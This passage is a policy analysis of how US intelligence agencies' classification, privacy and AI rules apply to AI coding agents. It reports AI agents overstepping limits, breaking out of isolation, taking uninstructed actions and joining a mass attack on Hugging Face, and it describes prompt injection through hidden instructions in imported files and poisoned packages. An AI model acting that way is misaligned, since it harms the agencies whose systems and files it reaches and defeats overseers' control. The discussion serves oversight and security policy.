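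Attacks have not so far risen in step with the number of flaws discovered. The Next Web reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities known to have been exploited among those it logged in the first half of 2026, and that the firm considers the threat from AI-assisted discovery overhyped on current evidence. An isolated network has some further protection because an attacker must first get inside. Unpatched flaws there matter most when a malicious person, a poisoned package or a harmful agent is already inside.

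An air gap doesn't solve the problem of excess permissions either. It stops an agent from sending files to the internet, but an agent with too much access can still open, change or delete the wrong files on the network. On a Top Secret network, those files may be more valuable than anything the agent could have reached outside.

Prompt injection is harder to exploit on an isolated network, because an attacker outside it cannot watch how the agent responds and try again, or receive stolen files directly. But imported documentation or collected intelligence can still contain a hidden instruction, and an instruction to weaken a security check can work without any connection to the attacker.

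Isolating the network helps more against poisoned packages, because staff can inspect each one before bringing it in. If they miss a poisoned package, it may spread to every project that uses the internal copy. It may also stay longer. A public registry can withdraw a package within hours, but the internal copy remains until a warning reaches the isolated network and someone acts on it.

A complete air gap would have kept the agents' uninstructed actions from reaching outsiders in both July incidents. According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they did not break out of its sandboxes. OpenAI's agents did defeat their isolation, so an agency should not treat a software barrier on a connected network as an air gap. But OpenAI also lost control of parts of its internal research systems, which an air gap would not have protected. Agents on an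 agency's isolated network could attack only the agency's own systems.

### An agent compared with a human insider

Security officials already worry about insiders who misuse their access or cause harm by mistake. A coding agent poses a similar problem. It has a valid account and works behind the defences that keep outsiders away, so its harmful actions may look like normal work.

Most of the methods an agency uses to find and deter disloyal employees do not work on an AI agent. The agent has no finances or foreign contacts to investigate, and the prospect of prison will not deter it. A developer who slips a backdoor into a program usually has a motive that investigators can look for, such as money, ideology or a grudge. An agent may cause the same damage because a sentence in a file misdirected it or because the backdoor helped it finish a task.

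Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that works on one copy has a good chance of working on them all. A trick that fools one of an agency's developers may not fool another, because they differ in background and judgement. Agents can also act together on a scale that human conspirators would find very hard to match, as 700 did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face.

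In other respects an agent is easier to control than a person. An agency can limit it to a single code repository, record every command it runs in a log it can't alter, and shut it down without a hearing. The agency can also test the agent before giving it access. AISI tested Mythos 5 on the same kind of task repeatedly, but no agency could put a new employee through 122 trials to see how often they broke the rules. Such tests are valid only for the model and permissions tested, so the agency would need to test a new version of the model even if it used the same account.

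## What may an agent read, and how is its output classified?

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three conditions for employees to read classified information. An agency must judge them eligible, usually by granting a clearance, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The order still defines the classification rules, as *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms. That paper is by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system.

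Need to know is narrower than a clearance because it covers only the specific information a person requires for an authorised government task. The order also allows senior officials to create special access programs, which admit only a small number of people and give their information stricter protection than other information at the same level. Compartments restrict access on the same principle.

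These conditions apply to persons, and an agent can't meet them because it has no clearance and can't sign an agreement. It fits better under the order's definition of an automated information system, which covers hardware and software that handle information. An agency must prevent unauthorised people from gaining access through such a system. The order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information. A developer who can question an agent that still holds a compartmented file therefore has access to the file, even if she never asks about it.

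The need-to-know rule limits what an agent may read on someone's behalf. Even if a developer is approved for five compartments, her agent should open only the files that the task requires. The agency also has to consider who will read the result. A session that starts on a schedule has no requester, so the agency would have to name someone whose access sets the limit.

### Combining pieces from different places

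Harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. Under Obama's order, an agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that no single item reveals and that meets the standard for classification. DoD's training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* includes the same warning about aggregated data.

An agent could easily produce such a compilation. It might find server names in one code repository, a maintenance schedule in another and a staff list in a third, then write a setup guide that shows which servers support a sensitive operation. Checking permissions file by file would not prevent this, because the agent would have permission to read every file.

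The order's definition of compilation covers only unclassified items. If two Secret facts together reveal something Top Secret, staff need a decision from an original classification authority, an official authorized in writing to make initial classification decisions. That official may already have covered the combination in a classification guide, a document that lists what to classify and at what level. Otherwise, an employee who thinks new information needs classifying has to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This works only if someone notices that the combination may need a higher classification, which is less likely when an agent has read dozens of repositories that its user has never read.

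### The marking rule in ICD 505

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy across the intelligence community. Section D.7 of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), covers the classification of AI output.

Under that section, an original classification authority decides how to classify an AI system and its contents, processes and output, taking compilation into account. Each agency's chief AI officer must then determine whether each AI has "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all that data. Control markings are labels, such as the name of a compartment, that further limit who may receive information. Staff may mark a particular output differently if established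 classification guidance supports this.

If the AI does not have that potential, staff classify its output as they would comparable material produced without AI.

The default can mark output so restrictively that hardly anyone may read it. If an agent has read files from two compartments, only people approved for both could read its output, and a small project may have no reviewer with both approvals.

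A person still has to apply the marking. Obama's order requires anyone who marks material derived from classified sources to be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, and to be trained at least every two years. If there are several sources, that person must also list them. An agent could suggest a marking and supply a log of the files it read, but a trained employee would have to take responsibility for the result.

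### Does "exposed" include files read during a task?

ICD 505 does not define "exposed". If the word covers only training, an agent could read a Top Secret file during a task without triggering the default. If it also covers files read during a task, the default could apply to nearly everything an agent produces after opening such a file.

The narrow reading has some support. The rule starts from the idea that data can change or influence an AI, and training changes a model permanently. The chief AI officer also makes the determination for each AI, which is easier if the AI's exposure is fixed than if it changes whenever an agent opens a file. And when ODNI specifies where an AI must run, it refers separately to data the AI "is interacting with".

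The broad reading is stronger. ODNI uses "trained or fine-tuned" (fine-tuning is further training on new data) elsewhere in the directive and could have repeated that phrase here. Section D.7 also refers to exposure "by an authorized recipient of that intelligence", which describes an employee giving material to an AI at least as well as it describes training. The rule's purpose supports this reading too, because a model can usually copy a file it has just read more reliably than one in its training data.

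Even under the narrow reading, output that included copied Top Secret code would be Top Secret, because the ordinary rules for derived material would still apply. The two readings differ over changes that use nothing from the classified file. Under the broad reading, an agency would have to mark those changes based on what the agent had read, whereas under the narrow reading it would mark them based on what they contain.

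"AI" also needs a definition here, because if it means a model the whole agency shares, one employee's compartmented file could raise the marking on everyone's output. Reading a file does not change the model, so it makes more sense to count exposure separately for each session, including any memory carried over from earlier sessions.

### Following one change

Suppose the program that imports shipping records is Secret and uses a compartmented Top Secret library that converts data from a collection system into ship positions. A developer approved for the compartment asks an agent to fix the date fault. The agent reads the library to check which date format it returns, then corrects one line of the Secret code.

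Because the agent interacts with the library, ICD 505 requires it to run on a system approved for Top Secret data, where the compartment's own rules also apply. So someone has to copy the Secret code onto that system first.

The agent could reproduce the library it has read, so under the broad reading its output takes the library's classification. The corrected line, the agent's test results and its description of the change all become Top Secret and carry the compartment's marking, although the line contains nothing from the library. Unless established guidance supports a lower marking, the fix can't go back to the Secret network, and a colleague with only a Secret clearance can't review it.

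A developer who read the same library and typed the same line would probably mark it Secret. Obama's order treats material as derived from classified information if it incorporates, paraphrases, restates or generates that information in a new form, and this line does none of these. The order also calls for the lower level when there is significant doubt about which applies. ICD 505 is more cautious about AI output. That caution is reasonable for a 500-line change, where a copied detail would be hard to find, but excessive for a one-line date fix that a reviewer can quickly understand.

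The marking can also spread. Suppose the developer merges the fix into the copy of the program on the Top Secret network. The next agent to open the changed file reads a line marked Top Secret, so its own change takes the same marking, even though the agent never opened the library. After enough changes, most of a Secret program could be marked Top Secret by default.

### Keeping the marking from spreading

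An agency could use a separate agent instance for each compartment. The instance that maintains the Secret code would see only a description of the library's inputs and outputs that the compartment's owners had approved at Secret, and would never open the library itself. If the description gave the date format, the agent could make the fix and its change would stay Secret. Separate instances prevent the exposure altogether, but they don't work when an agent must read both sets of code to understand a fault. They also require technical controls to keep the workspaces apart, and more computing capacity on networks that may have little to spare.

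Clearing an agent's memory between tasks is less effective. The agency would delete the files in the model's working context, the agent's notes and any cached copies, so that the library did not affect the next task. But the current change would keep its Top Secret marking and could still pass it to a later agent through the code. ICD 505 also requires the agency to keep audit records, which would contain Top Secret material and would have to be inaccessible to later agents.

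Only a specific classification ruling can lower the marking on a change that already exists. An original classification authority could state in a guide that the library's method for calculating positions is Top Secret but ordinary date handling in the import program is Secret. The developer could then check the line against the guide and mark it Secret. Someone approved for the compartment would still need to examine larger changes, since nobody else would recognise a number copied from the library. The fix would also have to cross a controlled link between the two networks, known as a cross-domain link. The NSA director sets requirements for these links under a June 2026 presidential memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

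Making rulings takes time from officials who already struggle to keep classification guidance current. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days and blamed "outdated procedures" for incorrect classifications (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). If the trial succeeds, the system would become the Pentagon's single digital reference for original classification decisions, and developers in the Pentagon's intelligence agencies might then find rulings quickly. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that AI could also speed up misclassification (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*).

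The best arrangement would probably keep agents out of the library by default, clear their memory after every task, and save rulings for the library's description and for common kinds of change.

### Which systems may receive classified information

Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026), issued on 30 March 2026, prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to an environment without the right accreditation or protection. CUI is unclassified information that agencies must still protect, such as some personal or technical data.

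One reason for such a ban is that a public AI service could keep, reuse or expose uploaded data without the agency being able to check, a risk raised by an expert quoted in ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026).

The ban refers to staff who "input" information, wording that fits a chatbot better than an agent. A developer may give an agent access to a folder without knowing everything in it, and the agent then sends files to the model as it works. An agency should treat everything an agent can reach as information its user might enter. A very literal reading would exempt the files the agent sends, because no employee entered them, and that would defeat the purpose of the ban.

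It is also unclear what counts as infrastructure outside the agency's control. A supplier may run an accredited classified cloud for the government, and the notice does not specify whether a contract gives the agency enough control over it. The words "otherwise connected" suggest that ISOO is concerned about connections to unaccredited systems, so a supplier's accredited cloud should be acceptable. An agency that relies on one should get this confirmed.

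ISOO also describes types of AI system to help agencies assess them. An open system takes in new information and may adapt to it, and its output can vary even for similar inputs. A closed system stays the same until its developers or administrators change it. It is largely predictable, typically giving the same output for the same input, and uses only data available when it was built or deployed.

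A coding agent only partly fits the description of a closed system. Its model can stay fixed between updates, and ISOO gives pre-trained models as an example of a closed system. But a language model usually chooses each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different code. An ODNI official told FedScoop that AI systems produce "probabilistic results" and don't always give the same output for the same input. Turning off the random choice would make an agent more consistent, but its user still couldn't predict the code it would write for a new problem. The agent would also still read tickets, files and test results that didn't exist when the agency deployed it.

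ISOO's third type, the asymmetric system, is a closer match. It can take in outside information but does not pass the user's information beyond the session or a boundary that administrators set. An agent on an isolated network could work this way, but one connected to the internet might not, because even searching for an error message can send part of the code outside.

A system's type does not determine whether the ban applies. Under the notice, even a deterministic program can't receive classified information if it is connected to the public internet, while an unpredictable agent can if it runs on a properly accredited, isolated network. An agency should therefore check a system's connections and accreditation first, and should not assume that a "closed" system is safe.

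### Americans' data in test systems

Developers often test software on real records because invented ones may not reproduce a fault. In an intelligence agency, those records may contain information about US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. The shipping records could contain such information if they named an American shipping company.

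Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), a law journal comment by a Yale law student, describes the Pentagon's procedures. Staff may keep such information for up to five years before evaluating it, and must justify in writing any search of the unevaluated material.

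These duties also apply to copies of records in a test system. When the retention period ends, the agency has to delete the test copy as well as the original. It also has to find any records that the agent pasted into a test file, a log or a bug report. Code repositories keep earlier versions of files, so deleting a name from the current version may leave it in the history.

Government lawyers addressed AI models in interim guidance for the whole IC. AGORA's database of AI policies has an unofficial copy, *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). The guidance distinguishes between modifying a model, for example by fine-tuning it, and augmenting it by connecting it to data or tools. The Attorney General's procedures apply to either if it involves information they cover. Connecting an agent to a database of real test records would count as augmentation. The agent might search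 the database hundreds of times while tracing a fault, and the guidance does not settle whether one written justification could cover the whole task.

The guidance is stricter about information from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs electronic surveillance involving US persons and communications inside the country. An agency should not use this information to modify or augment a model without first coordinating with the Justice Department and ODNI. A developer who wanted to give an agent a few hundred emails intercepted under FISA as test data would need that coordination. The guidance also does not authorise agencies to share models augmented with information they have collected. NGA hopes to share agents across the IC, but it would need separate approval for any agent with such data attached.

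AGORA labels the document "proposed", but Feldman treats it as guidance that ODNI issued in November 2024, and the official web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* lists it. Feldman found no public revision, although the lawyers had planned to review it every six months.

Feldman argues that these rules make little sense for a fine-tuned model. An agency can delete a record from a database, but it can't reliably remove one document's influence from a model without retraining. Feldman would apply the rules to what users can see in a model's output instead of to its training data. This proposal's weakness is that models sometimes memorise and repeat their training data, and Feldman acknowledges that no safeguard against this is perfect. An agency can avoid the problem by not fine-tuning its coding agents on real records. Records that an agent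 only reads during a task remain in files that the agency can find and delete.

The Privacy Act of 1974 may also apply. It covers federal records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, and it gives people the right to see and correct their records and to sue an agency that breaks the Act. A test database could fall under the Act if developers look up real people by name, even just to test software. An agent asked to make testing easier might build such a search in minutes, before anyone had considered the legal consequences.

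Invented records avoid most of these difficulties. To test the date repair, an agent needs only a few made-up shipments whose dates put the day before the month. If a fault depends on an oddity in the real data that nobody has identified, an authorised employee could find the record that causes it, replace the names and other identifying details, and give the agent only the altered copy.

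## Which AI policies bind the intelligence agencies?

The rules on classified information and Americans' data apply whatever software an agency uses. A coding agent must also satisfy AI-specific rules from Congress, the president, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), ODNI, and the agencies and their parent departments. In general, a statute overrides a presidential memorandum, and a memorandum overrides anything that CNSS, ODNI or an agency issues.

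Few of these rules mention software development. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum from which ODNI had taken its minimum safeguards for AI. No public replacement has appeared, so it is unclear which of those safeguards the agencies must still follow.

### What Congress requires

The main statute is 50 U.S.C. 3334m, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces unofficially. Most of it instructs only the Director of National Intelligence, who heads ODNI. The director had until 22 December 2024 to write policies on how the agencies buy, build, use and maintain AI, and must review or revise each policy every year.

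The policies must include minimum guidelines for evaluating models. Congress's examples include when to retire a model that performs badly, what documents to give an auditor, and when to test a model against attempts to undermine it. Tests for prompt injection would fit here. The director must also set guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model.

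Congress amended the statute in December 2025 through the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The director's policies must now apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. Many commercial coding agents on a Top Secret network would use such a model. The IC's chief AI officer must also set testing standards in proportion to risk. Congress lists machine translation and object detection and recognition as common uses to test for. The list does not include coding, but it is not exhaustive.

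The Act gives other duties directly to the agencies. Each agency head must track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including how safe it is. By 18 December 2026, the IC's chief information officer must identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change, and each agency's AI chief must adopt a policy to promote sharing them. These sharing requirements support NGA's hope of sharing agents across the IC, but a weakness in a shared agent affects every agency that uses it.

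Congress singled out one product, the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. The director must write standards for removing it from the IC's national security systems, including those that contractors run. The ban covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". It is unclear whether that includes another company's coding agent running on a DeepSeek model that an agency hosts itself.

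The Act passed as part of the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in that bill, including one that creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to shape the department's AI policy. The committee's decisions could affect the IC elements inside the Pentagon.

A president can't repeal any of this by memorandum. But Congress left almost all the details to the director and wrote mainly about models. The same model can power an agent that can only read a code repository or one that can delete it, so evaluating the model alone would miss much of the risk.

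### What ICD 505 adds

The director signed ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 January 2025, about four weeks after the statutory deadline. It defines AI to include systems that make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", as a coding agent does whenever it edits a file.

Each IC element must have a chief AI officer, who oversees its AI until the element removes it from use. These officers sit on a council led by the chief AI officer for the whole IC. Each element also needs a process for approving a given AI for a given use. If an element approved a coding agent to write tests and later wanted it to change a live program, the element should decide separately whether to approve the new use. The directive is looser about security authorizations, requiring officials to consult the chief AI officer only "when necessary" to ensure compliance. An element could therefore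 add a coding agent to an already authorized system without its chief AI officer examining the security risk.

AI must be auditable, and each element of the intelligence community must audit its own AI periodically. ODNI does not say how often or list the records an auditor needs. For a coding agent, those records would have to include the files it read, the commands it ran and the changes it proposed, because the finished code does not show whether the agent opened anything it should not have.

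The IC's chief AI officer must also designate a registry in which elements document every AI model. If someone discovers a flaw in a model, a registry would help an agency find out who else uses it. But one model can run hundreds of agents with different permissions, and the model's entry need not describe any of them. The chief AI officer decides what an entry contains and could ask for the agents' permissions too.

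Agencies must carry out impact assessments and follow minimum risk practices. An agency can waive a minimum practice on its own authority, but must report the waiver to the IC's chief AI officer within three days. That officer then makes the waiver available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. Reporting after the decision would not stop a bad waiver from taking effect, but someone outside the agency would learn of it.

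A department's own rules can be weaker. The Department of Homeland Security, which contains two IC elements, updated its AI directive in September 2026. The department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers need no independent review and never expire.

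ICD 505 also requires at least 30 days' notice of some harmful changes to AI systems. Suppose DIA hosts a model that NGA's coding agents use, and DIA plans to replace it. If the replacement could seriously disrupt NGA's work, DIA must notify the IC's chief AI officer at least 30 days ahead. If the supplier withdraws the model without warning, DIA must give notice as soon as it can. The rule does not cover changes an agent makes to code, so it would not require notice if an agent broke a program that two agencies share.

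Staff may use "malicious techniques" on an agency's AI only if the agency's AI chief approves the techniques in advance for an authorized activity. For example, a security team would need this approval before hiding instructions in a ticket to see whether an agent follows them.

ODNI wrote ICD 505's provisions on human control with analysis in mind. Staff remain responsible for decisions and outcomes that come from AI "insights", and must be able to reject the AI's recommendations when appropriate. A developer who can reverse an agent's change after it takes effect might satisfy that wording, so ICD 505 does not clearly require a human in the loop for coding agents.

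### Tools that ICD 505 exempts

An agency can try out a commercial product without following ICD 505 if the only purpose is to decide whether to buy it. The exemption ends if the agency also uses the product in its operations. For example, a team could let an agent repair a copy of the shipping records program as a trial, but the trial would no longer be exempt if the team then put the repaired version into use.

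AI that anyone can use free of charge is also exempt from all but the section on the risk framework, provided the agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as the public, and has not modified it. Read literally, this exemption could include a free coding model that an agency downloads and runs unchanged on a classified network. That would be hard to reconcile with the December 2025 amendment, in which Congress told the director to cover publicly available models in classified environments as far as possible.

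The exemption for AI from a parent department could have a larger effect, because 16 of the 18 IC elements (all but the CIA and ODNI) belong to a department. ICD 505 does not apply to AI that the department makes available, as long as it is not used for intelligence purposes or hosted on IC networks.

The coding tools that the Pentagon tried to buy for the whole department in February 2026 would have met the condition about the supplier. A version hosted in a cloud for sensitive but unclassified information would probably also have been outside IC networks. Whether the remaining condition was met would have depended on the work. An NGA developer could have used the tool to repair the agency's leave-booking system without following ICD 505, but would probably have had to follow it when using the tool on software for analysing satellite images.

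ODNI does not define "intelligence purposes". It makes more sense to judge the use of a coding tool by what the finished program is for than by the coding task. Someone could argue that fixing a date format is software maintenance whatever the program does, but that reading would exempt nearly every coding tool a department supplied, because coding tools are always used to write or maintain software.

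The Pentagon cancelled that purchase, but the same question would arise for any coding agent it offered through GenAI.mil or another department-wide service. The exemption would not cover an agent on the Top Secret network where DIA runs its chatbot, because that is an IC network. An agent on the Pentagon's own Secret network might qualify if its work had no intelligence purpose. No official appears to have said publicly which coding tools are exempt. A developer may move between exempt and covered work several times a day, so an agency would find it simpler to apply ICD 505 to all of the developer's work.

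A Pentagon tool that ICD 505 does not cover must still follow the Pentagon's own rules. The Department of War's September instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), requires human approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must also treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write, and that they may enter the department's non-public code only into approved AI that runs on the department's own systems.

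These rules are more useful for coding agents than ICD 505's because they concern code. MeriTalk also reports exemptions for certain intelligence community code, but it mentions them next to the code-sharing rules, so they may not affect the AI requirements.

### NSPM-11's four pillars and its deadlines

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It sets out four "pillars":

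- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI, and customize it or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** they must test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This pillar also limits a supplier's power to disable or alter a system.
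- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting privacy and civil liberties.

The memorandum defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. An agency could therefore meet this standard with a human on the loop if that person could detect a bad change and reverse it.

The pillars are broad, and the White House ordered officials to provide the details in further documents. Four of them are especially relevant to coding agents.

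| Document | Deadline in 2026 | What officials had to do by then | Public sign by mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Issue it | None |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Issue it | None, as one would expect |
| Joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October | Develop it and submit it for review before publication | None apparent |
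| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Submit them for review before any publication | None apparent |

CNSS and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, are responsible for the governance policy. The policy must contain implementation and reporting requirements, and match OMB's AI rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules include minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI, so the new policy could restore some of what Trump rescinded.

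CNSS and OMB may have met the deadline even though no policy is public. The White House required them to issue a policy but didn't require them to publish it, so it may be on a network that outsiders can't see. The lack of public documents is even weaker evidence that officials missed the October deadlines, because they could have met those by sending drafts to the White House.

A delay to the governance policy would also delay agencies' work on their own rules. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update those rules to match the new guidance after officials issue it, and to review them every year. Agencies do not have to wait for any of this before following the instruction to adopt AI faster.

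Some recent federal advice on agents is public, but the intelligence agencies do not have to follow it. The incident practices that NIST and its partners published in October are voluntary and concern companies that train and evaluate advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST presented them as part of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, not as the baseline practices that NSPM-11 requires. The NSA also helped write the international guidance on agentic AI, which encourages organisations to introduce agents gradually but does not require them to.

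### What survived the rescission

ICD 505 leaves its minimum risk practices to a risk framework that the IC's chief AI officer must establish. That framework must include the practices and use restrictions in two White House documents from October 2024. They are National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), issued under President Biden (White House, 2024), and its companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024). An agency's impact assessments must also be consistent with both documents.

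NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the companion framework, but NSM-25 required that framework, and it is the most obvious example of associated guidance. ICD 505 therefore relies on two documents that no longer have force of their own.

The directive itself almost certainly survived, because ODNI issued it under the National Security Act, the AI statute and Executive Order 12333, and NSPM-11 rescinded none of them. The White House also told agencies to update their existing policies, which implies that those policies remain in force until someone changes them. Someone might still call the directive associated guidance too, because ODNI wrote that it advanced the goals of NSM-25.

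The duties that do not depend on NSM-25 therefore still bind the agencies. These duties include appointing AI chiefs, auditing AI, registering models, approving each use, testing for unexpected changes in performance and giving 30 days' notice. The rule on classifying AI output also remains in force.

It is harder to say whether the minimum practices still apply. The stronger argument is that they do, because ODNI made them part of its own directive, which binds the agencies until ODNI changes it. NSPM-11 does not forbid the practices, and the director has separate legal authority to require them. But an agency in a hurry could argue that it need not follow practices the president has withdrawn, and ODNI has issued no public ruling to the contrary.

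The answer may also depend on whether the IC's chief AI officer had finished the risk framework before June. A completed framework that spelled out the practices would be easier to defend than a reference to rescinded documents. In March 2026, ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). It is unclear whether this framework was the one ICD 505 requires or a separate project.

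If the minimum practices have lapsed, the three-day rule for waivers applies only if ODNI has added practices of its own, because agencies otherwise have nothing to waive. The lapse would weaken the rules for free public tools even more, because the risk framework is the only part of ICD 505 that covers them, and it may now have no required content.

The loss of the 2024 framework may have removed few safeguards from routine coding. The framework banned some uses of AI and singled out "high-impact" uses for additional scrutiny, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Using an agent to correct dates in shipping records might not have counted as high-impact. Using one to build a program for choosing surveillance targets would more likely have counted, but the rules might have applied only to the finished program,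 not to the agent that wrote it.

There is no public sign that ODNI has amended ICD 505 to deal with the rescission. The public version has one technical amendment, which reflects three orders Trump signed on 20 January 2025 and the repeal of an earlier order on diversity. It still refers to Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, which one of those three orders had revoked, so ODNI has left an outdated reference in the directive before.

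In late July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 505. The Federation of American Scientists' own list showed the original January 2025 date and no later amendment. Trump had rescinded the companion framework, but the web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed it that month, probably because nobody had updated the page rather than because ODNI considered the framework binding.

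### What NSPM-12 gives CNSS and the NSA director

A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. It re-establishes CNSS with a chair from the National Security Council staff and four members representing the Pentagon, ODNI, OMB and the NSA. Every agency that owns or operates a national security system must comply with the committee's directives and standards.

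NSPM-12 has no rules specifically for AI agents, but it could make the missing governance policy much stronger. If CNSS issues that policy as a directive, agencies will have to follow it on all their national security systems. The CIA would also be bound, although its director has no seat on the committee and can recommend an adviser to it. Until CNSS sets different requirements, NIST's security standards are the minimum for these systems.

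CNSS can also order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The NSA director, as National Manager for these systems, can issue emergency directives with the same scope. The threat must be substantial, or there must be intelligence that an adversary is able to attack and intends to. If researchers disclosed more flaws like those Check Point found in a coding tool in February, the NSA director could order agencies to switch the tool off on national security systems, including those that contractors operate for them.

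However, the NSA director's power over permanent rules is shrinking. CNSS had until 10 September to decide which of the director's non-emergency binding directives to keep, and to move those into its own directives. The director must then rescind the originals as appropriate. A lasting requirement for coding agents would therefore come from CNSS, which may take longer to agree on one than a single official would.

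NSPM-12 also requires new standards for reporting security incidents. The NSA director had until 11 August to recommend them, and CNSS then had 60 days to update its policies. Agencies have another 60 days after the standards come out to revise their own policies, so they could finish as late as about the second week of December under this schedule. The standards will include reporting thresholds. If those thresholds cover only outside attackers, an agency might not have to report an AI agent that got around its controls without being told to.

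The White House placed broad limits on all these powers. No measure under NSPM-12 may "impede the conduct or support" of IC activities, and the memorandum does not authorize anyone to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action. An agency that relied on a coding agent to maintain a collection system could use this wording to resist an order to switch the agent off. NSPM-12 does not specify how to settle such a dispute.

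### The argument over NSPM-11

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, opposes the rescission. It argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the concrete steps listed in the 2024 framework. EPIC also objects that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy of "American citizens", although legal protections for US persons also cover many noncitizens.

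The administration argues that earlier rules slowed agencies down and left them dependent on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the new approach will give intelligence staff advanced AI while ensuring that they use it responsibly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the change a decisive shift from putting governance first to prioritizing speed.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assess the memo separately, and both see less of a break with the past. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technologies, finds "more continuity than change". He argues that both presidents' memoranda make people responsible for what AI does, but he doubts whether this administration will respect the checks that make such responsibility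 meaningful.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, is more positive. He argues that the memorandum requires agencies to move quickly and maintain safeguards at the same time. In his account, an agency would test an AI system before use, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off when something goes wrong. But he accepts that the value of a standard depends on how well compliance can be verified.

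EPIC and Horowitz can both be right, because Horowitz is comparing principles while EPIC is comparing instructions. An agency preparing to use coding agents needs the instructions. NSPM-11 requires it to test an agent, but without the standard methods, each agency has to decide what the test should include and what counts as passing. EPIC's criticism is therefore accurate for the current public rules, though the governance policy and the October documents could address much of it if they are detailed enough.

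Both Council experts want Congress to stay involved. Nguyen wants it to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability measures into law and fund independent evaluation. For the intelligence agencies, Congress could amend an existing statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m. Minimum safeguards in the statute would still apply if a president rescinded a memorandum, but they would be harder to update as coding agents changed. Congress could reduce that problem by legislating only the basic duties, such as testing an agent with the permissions it will have in use, and leaving the test methods to the director's annual review.

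## Do existing software-security rules fit coding agents?

A coding agent is a program running on a government computer, so security rules for ordinary software apply to the agent as well as to the code it writes. These rules fill some of the gaps in the AI policies by setting workable requirements for accounts, logs and code review. They are much vaguer about an agent that changes after an official has approved it, which happens whenever its supplier replaces the model.

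### Authorization to operate under ICD 503

Intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, or ICD 503, when they accept the security risk of a system. ODNI issued the current version on 25 October 2024 to replace one from 2015. It covers systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, and other systems that the intelligence community operates and funds mostly from the national intelligence budget.

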